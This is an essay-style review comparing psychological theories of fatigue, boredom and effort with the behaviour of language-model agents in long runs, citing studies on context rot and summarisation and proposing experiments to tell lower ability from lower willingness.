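Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" in 1998 for the idea that self-control runs down with use. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) describes the usual test. Some participants start with a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, while others do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control. If the first task drained a shared store of self-control, the participants who did the harder version should do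 worse on the second task.

In *Commentary: Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise with Replication Science*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their earlier analysis of published studies found an average depletion effect of d = 0.62, meaning that the depleted group did worse than the other group by 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 67% of the time. But another analysis found that small studies had biased the average, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

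Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues then organised a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, which did not reproduce the effect. Dang (2016), in *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the first task may have been too weak. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to override the habit, a switch that the replication left out.

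Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tested ego depletion again in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. Their main estimate was d = 0.06 and was not statistically significant. If a depleted person were paired at random with a non-depleted one, an effect that small would mean the depleted person did worse only about 52% of the time. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30. When the researchers included the participants they had planned to exclude, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, and it seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams argue that the study is inconclusive. Still, two large replications have failed to find a clear effect, so depletion is a weak basis for predictions about people and a weaker one for predictions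 about agents.

Generating text doesn't deplete any reserve inside a language model. A token budget does run down, but a pause doesn't refill it. The context window resembles depletion more closely, because work fills it and leaves less room for the next task in the same run. But a pause doesn't empty it, and the harness can clear it without one. Once the harness removes every trace of a task, that task can't affect the next one.

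### Fatigue as the value of a pause

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, explain fatigue without a store that runs down. Like Kurzban and colleagues, they treat fatigue as a sign of an opportunity cost, but they specify what a person gives up by working. Work takes time from rest, when the brain goes over past experience, which can improve later decisions. Their main example is replay in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. When a rat rests, cells there fire in sequences that match routes through its surroundings. These cells can represent only one location at a time, so the rat can't replay one route while running along another.

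In their model, the net value of one step of replay is

γ^τ × B − (1 − γ^τ) × V

B is how much the step would raise future reward, and V is the expected future reward from acting immediately. γ is the discount factor, and τ is the time replay takes relative to the time an action takes. B is the product of how much better the animal would choose in the replayed situation and how often it expects to be there again.

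Suppose V is 10, γ is 0.95 and τ is 0.04, an estimate based on rats. The rat then loses about 0.02 points by delaying. If replay would improve its choice at a junction by 0.05 points and it expects to pass the junction twice, B is 0.1, so it should stop and replay. Once it knows the maze, B is close to zero and it should keep running.

In simulations by Agrawal and colleagues, an agent learning a maze did not replay on its first trial, because it had nothing useful to replay. It then replayed a lot while it was still learning, and stopped once it knew the maze well. It replayed less in an easier maze. This fits the findings that hard tasks tire people more and that rest helps. But Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had directly tested whether fatigue tracks the value of replay. They also cite an experiment that fits less well, in which a boring task raised people's ratings of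 fatigue more than a demanding one did.

A language-model agent doesn't review its experience during a pause, because the model does no computing between requests. Its developers may later train the model on records of its runs, but the agent doesn't decide when this happens or stop work for it. Reasoning before an action is closer to such a pause, since it delays the next action while the model draws conclusions from what is already in the context. Compaction is also closer when the agent chooses when to do it, as in the experiments by Devoto and colleagues.

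For either to play the role of fatigue, the agent would have to pause more when a pause is worth more. An experimenter could test this by letting agents write notes after a repair, telling some that ten similar repairs will follow and others that only one will. The notes are worth more to the first group, so those agents should put more work into them if they respond to the value of the pause. Writing notes still uses tokens, so this kind of rest would not help an agent that was short of them.

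### Boredom as the value of exploring

Agrawal and colleagues give boredom a similar role, except that the alternative is to explore the outside world. They add the value of information to an option's expected reward. Suppose one task always gives 1 point, while another task's reward starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 point each round with equal probability. The second task's expected reward stays at 0, but the chance that it gives more than 1 point rises from 25% after 2 rounds to 40% after 16 and 46% after 100. The longer someone stays with the first task, the more useful it becomes to check the second, because she can switch if it is now better and go back if it isn't.

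People seem to value information in this way. Agrawal and colleagues describe an experiment by Geana and colleagues in which people predicted the next number in a series. They spent the most time on a version with a pattern to learn, although they could have earned more on a version that showed them the answer in advance. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, people avoided the more monotonous of two options, and the amount of information in what they had seen helped predict their choices. In *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024) point to boredom as a reason people don't always choose the least demanding task.

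An agent can meet part of this condition. If it has two search tools and one was failing earlier, trying that tool again could help with the remaining searches. But information is valuable only if the agent can use it later. An agent loses what it learns on its last task when the run ends, unless it writes the information to a file that a later run will read. On this theory, an agent with one nearly finished task has little reason to be bored, however repetitive the task is.

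The models tested by Wang and colleagues chose between the lists before doing the work, so their reported tedium aversion doesn't show that an agent gets bored. A better experiment would have an agent repeat an easy task and let it check another task whose reward may have changed. If the agent were bored in the sense of Agrawal and colleagues, it would check more often after a long stretch of the same work and when many rounds remained. If it checked every tenth round regardless of these conditions, it would be following a routine rather than showing boredom.

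### Effort as an unpleasant feeling

Kurzban and colleagues argue that the unpleasant feeling of effort pushes a person to stop using limited mental processes on the current task. This account would apply to an agent only if the agent had an unpleasant experience that made it less willing to continue.

Researchers can test whether further work makes an agent less willing to continue, but they have no agreed way to test whether it experiences anything. An agent's remark that a task is tedious is weak evidence of experience, because its training text contains many such remarks by people. Anthropic found emotion representations that can influence a model's choices, but this doesn't establish that the model feels anything.

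The quitting rule doesn't require an agent to feel a cost, so the predictions about quitting are the same whether or not it does. If two agents respond to every input with the same probabilities, they will stop equally often, even if only one of them has feelings.

### Accuracy as the context fills

Long runs often go worse as they continue, and some researchers call this fatigue. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) combines three measurements into a "Fatigue Index": how little the model draws on the original prompt, how far its internal state has drifted, and whether its next-token predictions have become unusually certain or uncertain. In nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, a high index was a good predictor of worse performance and repetitive text. *Chatsparent* (2026), a demonstration of the index, adjusts how the model generates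 text when the index is high.

Marwah and colleagues present the index as a warning of unreliable output. When they added irrelevant text to bring the context to 1,446 tokens, the model drew very little on the prompt at any of the 60 steps they measured. Human fatigue builds up with work, but this effect was present from the first step. *CORVUS* (2026) cites research in which a longer input lowered accuracy even when the model retrieved all the information it needed. In the quitting rule, this loss of ability lowers the chance of success, but the agent may be as willing to work as before.

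The contents of the context matter as well as its length. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models on long searches. As the context grew, the agents gave up more often or gave more wrong answers they were unsure of, long before the window was full. At a given length, this was generally more common when more of the earlier steps had been unsuccessful.

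Asking the agents to continue barely helped. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, it lowered the share of these failures from 58.2% to 57.8%. Summarising the history whenever it reached 32,000 tokens had a much larger effect.

| GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp | Ordinary runs | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up, or unsure and wrong | 58.2% | 1.4% |
| No answer before a limit | 0.0% | 41.6% |
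| Correct | 33.8% | 49.0% |
| Average tool calls | 27.7 | 62.8 |

The summaries got the agent to keep searching without any rest. This looks like a change in willingness, so a loss of ability may not fully explain why it had stopped before. The agent may have stopped because it expected to fail. A record of failed searches is evidence that the next search will fail, and a summary may leave out much of that evidence. Stopping was sometimes a mistake, since the share of correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points with the summaries. But most of the runs that no longer ended in giving up ended with no answer.

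Shortening the history can also hurt performance. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine models carry out sequences of steps, such as updating several account balances. Success fell as the sequences got longer, and it fell faster when the harness kept only a short recent history and a record of the current state. Putting all the steps into one prompt didn't slow the decline. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context. The tasks were artificial and many of the models were small or old, so this may not hold for current agents. But it makes sense that removing old text would help when it records failed searches and hurt when it contains results the agent still needs.

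Long tasks can also fail more often without the agent getting worse at any step. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. In Mittal's long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This drop may not be fatigue either, because one wrong balance can make every later balance wrong.

### The same task in a fresh context

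In people, willingness can change while performance stays the same. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Blain and colleagues in which people did demanding memory and switching tasks for six hours. They performed as well at the end as at the start, but became more impulsive when choosing between money now and more money later. An experimenter testing for something similar in an agent has to measure its success and its quitting separately.

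She could give a new task, unrelated to the agent's earlier work, to some copies with the old history and to others with a fresh context. In each group, the harness would make half the copies work for a fixed number of turns and let the other half stop whenever they chose. The numbers below are invented to show what she might find.

| Explanation | Success when made to work: old / fresh | Quitting when free to stop: old / fresh |
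|---|---|---|
| Lower ability | 20% / 50% | 10% / 10% |
| Lower willingness | 50% / 50% | 40% / 10% |
| Could be either or both | 20% / 50% | 40% / 10% |

In the last row, the agent may be quitting because it correctly expects to fail. To test this, the experimenter should repeat the comparison with an easier task that both groups almost always complete when they aren't allowed to quit. If copies with the old history still quit more often, lower ability can't explain the difference.

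She also needs a group whose context contains an equally long text that the agent has only read. If these copies do as badly as those with a history of work, the length of the context is the cause. A final group could wait an hour before starting the new task. Waiting should make no difference unless the agent can see from a timestamp or message that time has passed.

### Imitating a tired person

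An agent might also act tired because its model learned from text written by people. In that text, long work sessions may often end with shorter replies, careless mistakes or a suggestion to carry on tomorrow. The model could repeat this pattern even though nothing has tired it.

If an agent seems fatigued because it imitates tired people, its behaviour should follow signs that a person would be tired. An experimenter could give two copies the same history, but with timestamps that show one hour of work in the first and fourteen hours ending at 3 a.m. in the second. The second copy should then give up sooner. The prompt should state that nobody will read the report until the following week, because otherwise the agent might stop early to let a tired user go to bed.

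The most telling observation would be recovery after imaginary rest. The experimenter could add a line to the agent's history saying that work has resumed after a night's sleep, and change nothing else. The added line frees no context space and removes no failed attempts, so imitation would be a good explanation if the agent then worked longer or more carefully. As a control, other copies of the agent should get a neutral line of the same length.

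Neither Marwah and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues varied signs of human tiredness, so their results can't show whether imitation of tired people contributed. Imitation isn't needed to explain the effect of irrelevant text, which contains no sign that anyone is tired. The cause matters to an operator because the remedies differ. Removing timestamps and remarks about long hours could help an agent that imitates tired people, but an agent that loses accuracy in a long context needs a shorter history that keeps the results it still has to use.
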